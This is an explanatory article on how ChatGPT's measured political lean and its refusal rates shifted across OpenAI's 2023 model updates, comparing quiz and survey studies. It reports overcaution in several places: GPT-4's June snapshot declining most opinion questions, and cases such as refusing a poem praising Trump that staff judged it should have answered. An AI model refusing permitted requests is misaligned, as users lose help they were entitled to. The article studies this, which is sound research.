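# How ChatGPT's measured political lean and refusals changed across its 2023 updates

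## What was being measured, and what was being updated?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Researchers began giving it political quizzes and opinion surveys that December and continued through 2023, while OpenAI replaced the models behind it several times. Their results differed, partly because they tested different models and partly because they counted different things. Some placed its answers on the left, some placed a later version's answers nearer the centre, and one group found that a newer model had become less willing to answer opinion questions at all.

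### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the two stages of building ChatGPT. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up grammar, facts and some of the biases in that text. In fine-tuning, people shape how the model replies. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies that the model had produced. OpenAI used those rankings to train a separate "reward model" that scores replies, and used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards replies with high scores.

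Fine-tuning matters most here. The pre-training text contains many sides of most political arguments, so the same model can produce a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer or a polite refusal. Fine-tuning changes which one it gives by default, without new pre-training. OpenAI could not write a rule for every question, so it gave its reviewers general guidance (one example was "avoid taking a position on controversial topics"), and the model generalised from their ratings to questions that no reviewer had seen. A small change in the ratings can therefore unintentionally change an answer about taxes. Answers may also change without new ratings. In December 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that separate training runs on the same data can differ in refusals and even in political bias.

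The training text seems to have changed little for most of the period. The GPT-3.5 model behind the first ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and as late as 27 September 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes presented web browsing as the way to get past a September 2021 data limit. So a shift in political answers between, say, December and January is unlikely to have come from training on newer news.

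### Several products under one name

Someone who "tested ChatGPT" in 2023 may have tested any of several things.

Most people used the free website, which ran one dated version at a time and displayed its label, such as "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version". Free users could not go back to the previous version after an update. From February OpenAI also sold a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, and from 14 March subscribers could pick GPT-4, a newer and more capable model. So two people could ask the website the same question on the same day and get answers from different models.

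Programmers could also use the API, which lets software send questions to a model directly. OpenAI opened it to the chat models on 1 March 2023 with *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. The API offers fixed snapshots whose names end in their month and day, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (1 March) and gpt-4-0314 (14 March). It also offers generic names, such as gpt-4, which point to whichever snapshot OpenAI currently recommends. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI promised not to change a snapshot in ways that affect its outputs, but this promise did not cover the generic names. A researcher who ran a script using "gpt-4" in May and again in July tested two different models, possibly without noticing.

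A snapshot tested through the API may not behave like the ChatGPT website. In the March post, OpenAI called gpt-3.5-turbo "the same model used in the ChatGPT product", but this confirms the match only for that date. API users also choose settings that the website fixes for its visitors, including the temperature, which controls how random each answer is. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the year's best-known comparison, tested the March and June snapshots through the API at a low temperature. It is good evidence about those models and somewhat weaker evidence about what website visitors saw.

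Some research with "ChatGPT" in the title may not have tested ChatGPT. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Willison relays the finding of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a much-discussed 2023 paper on ChatGPT's political bias had tested an older GPT-3 model instead.

### The updates, by date

The website entries below come from OpenAI's release notes. The API entries come from its posts of March, June and November 2023, the last titled *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). The final row is based on a short post on the ChatGPT account on X (OpenAI, 2023).

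| Date | What changed | What OpenAI said of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec 2022 | Website: "Dec 15 version" | "less likely to refuse to answer questions" | OpenAI, release notes |
| 9 Jan 2023 | Website: "Jan 9 version" | Generally better on many topics, improved factuality | OpenAI, release notes |
| 30 Jan 2023 | Website: new version of the model | Improved factuality and mathematics | OpenAI, release notes |
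| 13 Feb 2023 | Website: free model altered; a faster model becomes the default for Plus | Free model altered "in order to serve more users" | OpenAI, release notes |
| 1 March 2023 | API: gpt-3.5-turbo, with snapshot 0301 | Same model as in ChatGPT | OpenAI, March post |
| 14 March 2023 | Website: GPT-4 for Plus subscribers (API snapshot: gpt-4-0314) | Better reasoning, complex instructions, more creativity; nothing new for free accounts | OpenAI, release notes |
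| 10 May 2023 | Website: the "Legacy" GPT-3.5 model closes to new messages | New messages go to the default model | OpenAI, release notes |
| 13 June 2023 | API: 0613 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; generic names switch to them on 27 June | Easier to steer, able to call outside functions | OpenAI, June post |
| 6 Nov 2023 | API: gpt-4-1106-preview ("GPT-4 Turbo") and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | GPT-4 Turbo more capable, with knowledge to April 2023; both follow instructions better | OpenAI, November post |
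| About 11 Nov 2023 | Website: GPT-4 | No release note; OpenAI mentioned the date on 8 December | OpenAI, post on X |

OpenAI still edits the release notes page, but the three earliest notes there have the same wording as in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate*, written the day after the 30 January update. This suggests OpenAI has not reworded them since.

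OpenAI planned to switch the generic name gpt-3.5-turbo to the November model on 11 December but dropped the plan, so a test that used that name at the end of the year still reached a June model. The December 2022 entry is the only one in the table in which OpenAI described a change in refusals. When OpenAI added to its June post in July 2023, it listed "refusal behavior" among the things it tries to improve in new models, but it didn't say whether it wanted more refusals or fewer.

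### What "unannounced" can mean

When people described ChatGPT's political changes as silent or unannounced, OpenAI had usually announced an update, but in a sentence or two that had nothing to do with politics. Anyone could learn from the January notes that the model had changed on 9 January, but not whether its answers about abortion had changed with it. Chen and colleagues write that when and how OpenAI updates its models is "opaque". That is too strong about the timing of the snapshots, since their names include the date, but it is right about the effects.

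An update is strictly unannounced only if OpenAI published nothing about it at the time. There is some evidence of such updates, all of it indirect.

The date in the last row of the table comes from OpenAI's reply on 8 December to complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazier", in which it wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November. This implies an update on or about that day, but the release notes have no entry between 6 and 21 November. *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) reported that OpenAI had said on 6 November that ChatGPT would run on GPT-4 Turbo, so 11 November may simply be when the new model finished rolling out.

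The better evidence is the daily record in *ChatLog*. From 5 March, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day and scored the answers by their word overlap with reference answers. The score averaged 0.2816 until 23 March and 0.2965 from 24 March, stayed level for three months, then dropped to 0.2457 from 28 June. The daily scores had a standard deviation of 0.0035 or less within each period, so neither change looks like noise. The June drop fits the model switch that OpenAI had announced for 27 June. The March rise doesn't fit any model update in OpenAI's posts. On 1 March OpenAI had said the next release would come in April, and in June it called the 0613 models "the first update to these models". Its release note of 23 March, the day before the rise, introduced plugins but no new model.

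Tu and colleagues attribute the March step to a version change, and they are probably right, because a reading-comprehension score also fell from 58.07 to 48.20 between March and April. OpenAI had promised to announce version changes on a separate models page, so it may have posted a notice there. The daily questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, so we can learn very little about politics from the step.

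The longest gap in the release notes is for the free website, with no model update listed after 13 February 2023 for the rest of the year. Yet in its June post OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo, which it was then replacing in the API, as the model that "powers ChatGPT for millions of users". It seems unlikely that the website stayed on its February model all year, but the release notes contain no date for a change.

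None of this shows an unannounced change in ChatGPT's *political* answers in 2023. Catching one would have required asking it political questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with more recent chatbots and found shifts that lasted several days and then ended. For instance, on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral responses. Such shifts can therefore happen in a hosted chatbot, which is some reason not to rule them out for ChatGPT in 2023.

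### Lean and response rate

The tests of 2023 measured two quantities, and a model can change in one without changing in the other.

*Lean* is the side of the political spectrum on which a test places a model's answers. It describes only those answers and doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs. It is also separate from what the model says about itself. The Manhattan Institute's *Danger in the Machine* records that ChatGPT mostly denied having any political orientation when asked outright, though its answers to orientation tests included clear positions on race and privilege. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has defined what a chatbot's "opinion" is, and that its behaviour in ordinary use matters more. That is a fair objection to calling a quiz score the model's politics, but it applies less to comparing two versions on the same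 quiz.

*Response rate* is the share of questions the model answers directly. The rest are refusals, which are replies that decline to give the opinion or text the user asked for, with or without a reason. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023), OpenAI's staff used "refusal" only for replies that declined when the model should have answered, and the best-known case was a request for a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities. The wider definition is more useful for counting because it doesn't require judging whether the model was right to decline.

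A change in refusals can shift measured lean. Suppose a model answers ten questions, giving six left-leaning answers and four right-leaning ones. Its next version declines three of the questions that had received left-leaning answers and repeats its other seven answers exactly. The response rate falls from 100% to 70%, and the left-leaning share of the answers falls from 60% to 43% (three of seven). This looks like a move from left to right of centre, although the model has not switched sides on any question. Chen and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the final answers of two versions differ. Here it would be 30% if a refusal counts as a different answer. The mismatch rate can also be high while lean stays the same, since a model may change a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one on one question and do the reverse on another.

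### The two instruments

Most measurements of lean used political orientation quizzes, the most familiar being the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The test taker responds to each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. Agreeing with the statement about taxes moves the economic score to the right, and disagreeing moves it to the left. Other statements move a social score between libertarian and authoritarian. Each score runs from −10 to +10. The quiz's makers do not publish how much each answer weighs, so it is unclear what change in answers a one-point shift reflects. The quiz also has no "don't know" button, so when a chatbot declines a statement, the researcher has to press it for an answer or fill one in.

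In opinion surveys, researchers ask the model questions that pollsters ask the public. The main set, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US polls. Unlike quiz questions, many of these have no evident left or right answer, such as whether the United States will become more or less important in the world. To measure lean, researchers compare the model's answers across many questions with those of real groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and see which group they resemble most. OpinionQA was created for this kind of comparison, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) presents it as a way to check how well models match public opinion.

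Chen and colleagues used the same questions, but their main measure was response rate. On the item about America's importance, "more" and "less" both count as answers, and a reply that an AI has no opinion counts as a refusal. A result from OpinionQA may therefore describe which way a model leans or only how often it answers.

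## Did ChatGPT move towards the centre in its first weeks?

David Rozado, a researcher at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, gave ChatGPT political quizzes three times between early December 2022 and mid-January 2023. In early December its answers were left of centre. About two weeks later they were nearer the centre, and Rozado suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model. In January they were on the left again, on a much longer list of quizzes. Taken at face value, these results mean that ChatGPT moved towards the centre with the 15 December update and back to the left with the 9 January update, although OpenAI's notes on those updates contain nothing about politics. There are more mundane explanations, and Rozado later described the December change in much milder terms.

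### Three rounds of quizzes

Rozado typed the questions into the ChatGPT website by hand, entered the replies in the online version of each quiz, and recorded the resulting label or position.

On 5 and 6 December he gave ChatGPT four quizzes: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. In Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, published a week later, he wrote that all four had classified its answers as left-leaning. ChatGPT had opposed the death penalty, supported a minimum wage, immigration and higher taxes on the rich, and agreed that people who refuse to work should still get benefits. His Political Compass result, which Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) relayed, was both left-leaning and libertarian. The Pew quiz instead assigns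 each person to one of nine groups in the American public, and it placed ChatGPT among the "Establishment Liberals".

Rozado then repeated the four quizzes on the version that OpenAI had released on 15 December. The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* quotes his newsletter from that time, where he wrote that the answers had "gravitated towards the center in three out of the four tests", in "stark contrast" to two weeks earlier. He welcomed the change and praised the chatbot for trying to give arguments on both sides. Campus Reform's *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*, which partly covers the same retest, adds that the results still skewed left.

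After the update of 9 January, Rozado started again with fifteen quizzes, the four from December and eleven new ones. He published the full dialogues on 20 January in *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023), so he must have done the new testing between those dates. He reported the results in March in a journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT scored on the left in fourteen quizzes and in the centre in one, the Nolan Test.

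These are the results by version for the four quizzes he used from the start. A dash means neither the journal article nor his Manhattan Institute report, also from March, gives a separate result.

| Quiz | 30 November version | 15 December version | 9 January version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Political Typology Quiz | Left ("Establishment Liberals") | "Establishment liberal" | No result: ChatGPT declined some questions |
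| Political Compass Test | Left, libertarian | – | Left-libertarian quadrant |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Left | – | "Progressive" |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Left | – | Left-libertarian quadrant |

The Pew row is slightly at odds with a move to the centre. Pew is the only quiz with a published label for both December versions, and the label was "Establishment Liberals" each time. The answers may still have changed, because that group is broad enough to allow some movement within it. But if the Pew result didn't move, then by the newsletter's count the results of all three other quizzes must have.

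### Three of four, or two of four?

By March, Rozado had changed the count, writing in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* that the system had moved towards the centre in two of the four tests. He calls the change "mild oscillations" over a short period, but doesn't mention the earlier figure or explain the difference. His Manhattan Institute report leaves out the December shift.

He may have looked at the results again and decided that one quiz had moved too little to count, or he may have retaken one of the quizzes and got a different answer. Either could be reasonable, but it would mean that at least a third of the original finding depended on a judgement call or a single sitting. The change of tone matters about as much as the change of number, because readers would want a "stark contrast" explained, while a mild oscillation could be ordinary variation.

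The count is also weak evidence by itself. If the update had not changed ChatGPT's politics, and each retaken quiz was equally likely to land a little nearer the centre or a little further out, at least three of four quizzes would still move inward 31% of the time, and at least two would do so 69% of the time. These figures treat the quizzes as independent, but they ask about many of the same issues, so a slightly more cautious run of answers would pull several of them inward together. The true chance of seeing at least three inward moves without any change in the model is therefore probably higher than 31%.

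Someone who thinks the shift was real could best reply, however, that a count of directions ignores the size of each change. If the Political Compass result had moved from deep in the left-libertarian quadrant to near the origin, that one change would be better evidence than four small ones. Rozado's wording in December suggests that he had seen a change like this, but his wording in March suggests that he hadn't.

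### What "fourteen of fifteen" counts

The January result, which became the one people quoted, mixes two versions of ChatGPT. The 9 January version refused some of the questions in the Pew quiz, so Rozado could not get a label from it. He used the result from the 15 December version, which had answered every question. He says so in the methods section of *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, but later in the article he mistakenly says he ran fifteen tests on the 9 January version. The main text of the Manhattan Institute report contains the same mistake, which an endnote corrects.

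Without the borrowed result, thirteen of the January version's fourteen results lean left. The share rounds to 93% either way, so the substitution is harmless if we only want to know whether ChatGPT's answers leaned left in its first weeks. But it is a problem for judging whether the update of 9 January changed those answers, because using a December answer for the January version assumes that the two versions would have answered alike.

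The refusals may be the clearest difference between the two versions in Rozado's published work. The December version answered every question on a quiz, while the January version declined some of the same questions. This doesn't show which side the missing answers would have taken. ChatGPT can also decline a question in one conversation and answer it in the next, so the quiz would have to be run more than once to be sure that the change of version caused the refusals.

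Fifteen quizzes provide more evidence than four, but the difference is smaller than the numbers suggest. Six of the fifteen come from a single website, IDRlabs, and one of those six is the Spanish test, which has the same name as an English one on the list. The quizzes also disagree about where the centre is. In a later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado accepts that such tests "inevitably exhibit their own calibration biases". These biases may fully explain the odd result in January, when the Nolan Test rated ChatGPT "Moderate" while the 2006 Political Ideology Selector rated the same model "Very liberal" and matched it with the Socialist Party.

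The January count does not contradict the December finding in the way most retellings suggest, because it records which side of the scale each result fell on, not how far it was from the centre. A model could move from far left to slightly left on every quiz and still be labelled left-leaning on all of them. ChatGPT's late December answers still leaned left, so a similar count then might have looked much the same as January's. To show that ChatGPT moved back, Rozado would have needed to compare scores on the same quizzes, but in March he published labels for January and only a general description for late December.

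### A preregistered study from the same weeks

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, designed their study more carefully. They preregistered three experiments, recording their plans before collecting the answers, which left them less freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from the Political Compass Test and two voting advice applications, which are websites that ask voters to agree or disagree with statements about current policy and then show which party's positions are closest to theirs.

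One of the two was the German Wahl-O-Mat. ChatGPT's best match there was the Greens, closely followed by the Social Democrats and then the Left Party, according to TUM (2023), the Technical University of Munich, where Hartmann is a professor. The Dutch equivalent, StemWijzer, gave a similar result. On the Political Compass Test, whose scales end at −10, ChatGPT scored around −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social one, according to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a paper that reviews earlier uses of the quiz on language models.

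The voting applications are useful because they avoid the problem that a quiz's author decides where the centre is. A voting application compares answers with the stated positions of real parties, so "closest to the Greens" has a fairly definite meaning, at least for a German voter.

Hartmann and colleagues also checked whether the result held when they made small changes. They repeated the original prompt once, and they tried a reversed order, a different level of formality, negated statements and a Spanish translation once each. That is more checking than Rozado reported, but one repetition gives only a rough idea of how much ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. Like Rozado, they typed the prompts into the website by hand, and they told ChatGPT to answer only with one of the given options. How much this forced choice contributed to the result is discussed later.

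Hartmann and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 January 2023, four days before the January version appeared, so they must have tested the original version, the 15 December version or both. If they ran the Political Compass Test on the 15 December version, a score of −7 is hard to reconcile with a large move towards the centre in December. If they ran it on the original version, the score agrees with Rozado's first round but doesn't show what the December update did. They wanted to find out which way ChatGPT's answers leaned and weren't comparing releases.

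The same 2024 review puts Rozado's Political Compass result at around −5 on both axes, two points closer to the economic centre than their December score. (It lists his model as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered through the API, but it also notes that he used the ChatGPT website, and his own article names the 9 January version.) The gap is better read as a sign that two teams with different prompts can differ by two points when both type the questions by hand than as a change in ChatGPT between December and January, which would be the opposite of the reversal in Rozado's account. A shift of that size between two of Rozado's own rounds would therefore need more support than one sitting of each quiz.

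### Real shift, chance or different tests

The change in the list of quizzes can explain only a little. Rozado used the same four quizzes in both December rounds, so the choice of quiz cannot have caused the shift between them. It cannot account for the whole January result either, because the January list included all four, and the three that gave a result on the 9 January version came out left. The eleven new quizzes made the result look more decisive. His prompts are a slightly more likely explanation than his list. In January he "often" added an instruction to choose one of the options, and if he prompted differently in late December, that could have allowed more neutral replies.

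Chance could still explain the apparent move towards the centre, because answers varied even in the first week. When a reporter at UnHerd (2022) gave ChatGPT the statement "The freer the market, the freer the people", it answered "Strongly disagree" and gave a justification, where Rozado had got only "Disagree". Both answers are on the left, but the Political Compass Test may score them differently. If a dozen answers soften in this way, the total drifts towards the centre without ChatGPT switching sides on any statement. The reporter thought the difference came from what each user had typed earlier. If so, chance is harder to rule out, because answers within one conversation influence each other. Sixty-two statements in a single chat would then be closer to one observation than to sixty-two, and Rozado doesn't say in his article how he divided his chats.

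However, Rozado reports that retakes of the same test varied only mildly, and in the Manhattan Institute report he calls repeated results "similar". Researchers at TU Dortmund later got similarly consistent results when they ran the Political Compass Test repeatedly. Every run landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, and they judged an answer near the centre "rather unlikely". If the December versions were equally steady, chance alone would not have moved a clearly left-wing result to the middle of the chart. But it could easily have caused a small shift, which is what Rozado described in March. He used the word "mild" for both the change between versions and the variation between retakes. He gave no figures for either, explaining that the website limited how many messages he could send, ChatGPT had no public API yet, and he could not retake the quizzes by hand often enough to estimate a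 spread.

ChatGPT may also have really moved towards the centre before OpenAI's next update reversed the shift. The timing fits, and fine-tuning can change political answers unintentionally. But this explanation requires two real changes in less than a month, and the evidence for each is thin. Two or three of the four quizzes support the move towards the centre, and the evidence for the move back is three quizzes with left-leaning labels. A simpler explanation is that the December update moved the answers slightly towards the centre and the January update left them there. Rozado's labels are consistent with both explanations.

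The most likely of these explanations seems to be chance, or a small real change that was hard to distinguish from chance. There is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT's answers leaned left, which Rozado found in all three rounds and Hartmann and colleagues found independently with different questions, than that OpenAI had steered the model to the centre by Christmas. Once he had the January results, Rozado rightly called his December analyses preliminary. Giving each version each quiz ten times might have settled the question, but OpenAI had replaced both December versions by the time he had reason to do this.

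## How often did ChatGPT decline opinion questions as 2023 went on?

Rozado found that ChatGPT's January version declined questions on one quiz that the December version had completed. In the summer of 2023, Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison, putting 1,506 opinion questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered nearly all of them in March but fewer than a quarter in June. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model that free users had, answered nearly all of them both times and slightly more in June, so no single trend describes ChatGPT in 2023.

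### The survey test

Chen and colleagues sent each question through the API as an ordinary user message, with a low temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt (background instructions that a developer can place before the conversation). The website may have used different instructions, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming its visitors saw the same results.

Chen and colleagues kept OpinionQA's multiple-choice format and added the line "Pick the best single option" to make the answer easy to extract. The question on America's future importance also listed "Refused" as an option, which is how pollsters record people who won't answer. GPT-4's March snapshot chose "less important". Its June snapshot responded that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, instead of choosing "Refused", which would have followed the format.

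| Questions | Model | March snapshot answered | June snapshot answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,506 opinion questions | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| 1,506 opinion questions | GPT-3.5 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| 100 sensitive questions | GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| 100 sensitive questions | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |

(For GPT-4 in June, Chen and colleagues give 22.1% in their text and 23.4% in a chart. The difference is about 20 questions and doesn't affect anything here.)

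Chen and colleagues don't explain how they identified a direct answer in the survey. If they counted any listed option, including "Refused", the high rates of direct answers may include some non-answers. A strict rule could have missed real answers in an unexpected format. A similar problem affected the paper's programming test, where the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had put extra formatting marks around its code, and 70% of the programs passed once Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code.

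But formatting probably explains little of the survey result. The June reply that Chen and colleagues quote is clearly a refusal. Another team, using its own rule for classifying replies, later found that the same GPT-4 snapshot almost never picked an option on the Political Compass Test.

Chen and colleagues don't report a second run for GPT-4, so how much its answers to these questions normally vary is unknown. But a net total of about 1,140 questions went from answered to unanswered, and chance would not shift that many answers in one direction at such a low temperature.

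One prominent criticism of the paper hardly affects its result on opinion questions. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a change in behaviour (how a model responds to a given prompt) need not be a change in capability (what it can do with the right prompt). Their example was a prime-number test in which every number was prime, so a model could fail it merely by changing its habitual answer. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime. The distinction between behaviour and capability is a good one, but declining to answer is a behaviour, and nobody had claimed that GPT-4 had lost the ability to answer opinion questions.

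### Why GPT-3.5's answers are the best evidence of drift

GPT-3.5 answered only about 36 more questions in June, a rise of 2.4 percentage points in its response rate, but 27% of its answers were different.

Some of that must be chance, since even at a low temperature a model can answer the same question differently twice. So Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot a second time and compared the two runs. The March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and the June runs on 7.0%. If the update had changed nothing, the March and June answers would have differed about as often as in a rerun, on somewhere between 40 and 105 questions, but they differed on about 400.

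The GPT-3.5 result is the strongest evidence that any model behind ChatGPT drifted on opinion questions in 2023, because Chen and colleagues also measured how much its answers varied by chance. Rozado's December comparison had no such baseline. GPT-4's drop in response rate is larger, but we have to infer from its size that it wasn't chance.

Changes in refusal cannot account for most of the 27% either. GPT-3.5 left 5.7% of the questions unanswered in March and 3.3% in June. Even if those were entirely different questions, a switch between answering and declining would explain at most 9 of the 27 points. On at least 18% of the questions, or about 270, GPT-3.5 must have picked one option in March and another in June. (Some of these could be moves to or from the "Refused" option, if the rule counted it as an answer.)

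The baseline is still fairly weak, because Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot only twice, and at a temperature that produces unusually steady answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* also uses repeated runs as its baseline, two per day, and every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between the two runs on one day. If Chen and colleagues did their reruns back to back, 2.8% and 7.0% may therefore be slightly too low. But the extra day-to-day difference in the 2026 study was small compared with the differences between models, and the larger figure would have to be about four times as high to reach 27%.

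*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* independently found that, when ChatGPT stood in for human survey respondents, the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Those answers imitated members of the public, so they don't measure refusals, but they do suggest that the instability wasn't limited to one set of prompts.

### Did the changed answers move left or right?

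Chen and colleagues don't report which way the models' opinions moved. They introduce the survey as a way to track how language models' opinion biases change, but they measure how often the models answered and how often their answers stayed the same. The published percentages would be the same whether GPT-3.5's changed answers had all moved in one direction or had cancelled out.

Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' replies, so the direction of the changes could be worked out. For each question on which GPT-3.5 changed its answer, one could check in the original poll whether the old and new options were more popular among Democrats or Republicans, then count the moves each way. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Many of the questions wouldn't count either way because Democrats and Republicans answered them alike, but with at least roughly 270 changed answers,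 a strong movement in one direction should be visible.

Comparing the political lean of GPT-4's two snapshots would be harder. Because refusals alone can shift measured lean, a fair comparison could use only the questions that both snapshots answered. There are at most about 330 of these, and they may well be the blandest in the set.

### Requests that a chatbot is supposed to decline

The sensitive questions in the table are a different kind of test, made up of 100 requests that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, such as one for a list of ways to make money while breaking the law. Chen and colleagues compiled the requests and labelled every reply by hand, because they thought it too hard for software to judge whether a reply answered directly.

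These requests have little to do with political opinion, but the two models again changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in its March snapshot and 5 in its June one, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. Chen and colleagues think that OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June and that GPT-3.5 became less cautious. The claim about GPT-3.5 is based on a difference of six requests, with no reported rerun, so it is weakly supported by this result alone. Still, the result makes the small rise on the opinion questions seem a bit less likely to be chance.

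GPT-4's replies also became much shorter, falling from more than 600 characters on average to about 140, partly because it answered fewer requests and partly because its refusals were shorter. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March snapshot refused with a paragraph of reasons, while the June snapshot wrote only "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that". GPT-3.5's refusals changed in a similar way. The response rate doesn't show this change because both kinds of reply count as refusals, but users would have noticed it, since someone given reasons can argue with them or rephrase the request.

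### Where a refusal begins

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, set out to sort ChatGPT's replies into answers and refusals, but found that many fitted neither group. They sent it 700 prompts about American political figures (such as "Write me a poem in praise of" a given politician), about a thousand questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, and 21 prompts based on a New York Post article that had accused ChatGPT of bias. After reading more than 2,000 replies, they had eight labels. Some were too rare to train a program to recognize, so they merged six of the labels back into two groups and dropped the other two.

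| Label | Replies | What ChatGPT did | Merged into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 1,060 | Did what the user asked | Compliance |
| Rejected | 346 | Turned the request down | Refusal |
| Redirected | 215 | Answered a related, more acceptable question | Refusal |
| Contradicted | 61 | Disputed something the prompt took for granted | Refusal |
| Disclaimed | 21 | Disowned its answer, then gave it anyway | Refusal |
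| Counselled | 3 | Urged the user to consider ethics or safety | Refusal |
| Don't know | 12 | Asked for more information and stopped | Not used |
| Incoherent | 3 | Made no sense | Not used |

The refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Under Reuter and Schulze's grouping, ChatGPT refused 38% of the 1,706 prompts, but only 20% if just outright rejections are counted. Both definitions are reasonable, so two research teams that chose differently could report a large apparent change in ChatGPT when nothing had changed. The "disclaimed" replies are especially hard to classify because they contain the answer the user wanted. Reuter and Schulze suggest that having several people label the replies would reduce personal bias, so the borderline cases in their data probably depend on one reader's judgement.

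A question's sincerity only loosely predicted whether ChatGPT would refuse it. Quora had already marked some of the questions as "insincere", meaning that the person wanted to shock, offend or state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. It refused a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be, but answered the insincere question "Does America really exist?"

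Reuter and Schulze then trained programs to do the sorting. The best of them, built on Google's language model BERT, recognised a refusal from ChatGPT's reply with 96.5% accuracy. Refusals are fairly easy to spot because they tend to contain stock phrases such as "sorry" and "AI language model". Predicting a refusal from the user's prompt alone was much harder. For this, they trained a second program on 10,000 more Quora questions, using the first program to label ChatGPT's replies. The second program was right 75.9% of the time, only about seven points better than predicting compliance every time, since ChatGPT complied with roughly 69% of the Quora questions in the test.

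Refusals are hard to predict partly because very small changes to a prompt, such as swapping one politician's name for another, could turn compliance into refusal. Chance also limits how well refusals can be predicted, so Reuter and Schulze suggest sending each prompt several times and predicting how likely a refusal is. Refusal would then be a matter of degree both in how far a given reply goes towards declining and in how often the same prompt is declined.

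*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals based on 200 prompts and 16 models, separates replies in which the model declines from a blunter kind of refusal, in which the company's API returns no text. A count of apologetic phrases would miss the empty responses.

### The November snapshots

Nobody seems to have repeated the OpinionQA test on the snapshots that OpenAI released in November 2023. The nearest substitute is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which gave the Political Compass Test to the June and November snapshots of both models in January 2024. It set the temperature to zero and counted replies as valid only if they chose one of the test's four options, so neutral replies were invalid.

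When the prompt listed the options without telling the models to choose one, three of the four snapshots gave no valid answers, and GPT-3.5's November snapshot gave one. When the prompt required a choice, both GPT-3.5 snapshots gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. GPT-4 gave hardly any, and its November snapshot was even more resistant than its June one, so its tendency to decline seems to have lasted through OpenAI's November update.

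These percentages come from a different test than the March and June figures, so they don't continue that series. GPT-3.5's June snapshot answered 96.7% of the OpinionQA questions but none of the Political Compass statements when it wasn't pressed to choose. That gap is due more to the tests than to the model, so it is more useful to compare snapshots that took the same test with the same prompts.

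The team also read 100 of the invalid replies, drawn evenly from ten models, four of them OpenAI's. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were flat refusals to answer. The model argued for both sides in 63 and for only one side in 22. A model that declines to give an opinion is therefore not necessarily neutral, since it can still argue for higher taxes, for example. If many of GPT-4's June replies to OpinionQA were like this, its response rate would have made it seem to say less than it did.

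A more capable model does not necessarily decline more often, although the more capable of OpenAI's June snapshots was the one that declined. *My Answer is C* (2024) put OpinionQA questions to open models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models refused 51.4% of them, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. It also found that the second release of a small model from the French company Mistral refused more often than the first.

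In March 2023, the shares of questions that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered in Chen and colleagues' survey were within four percentage points of each other. By June they were about 75 points apart. If the website's models behaved like the snapshots, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber that summer could have switched from a model that answered nearly every survey question to one that declined most of them.

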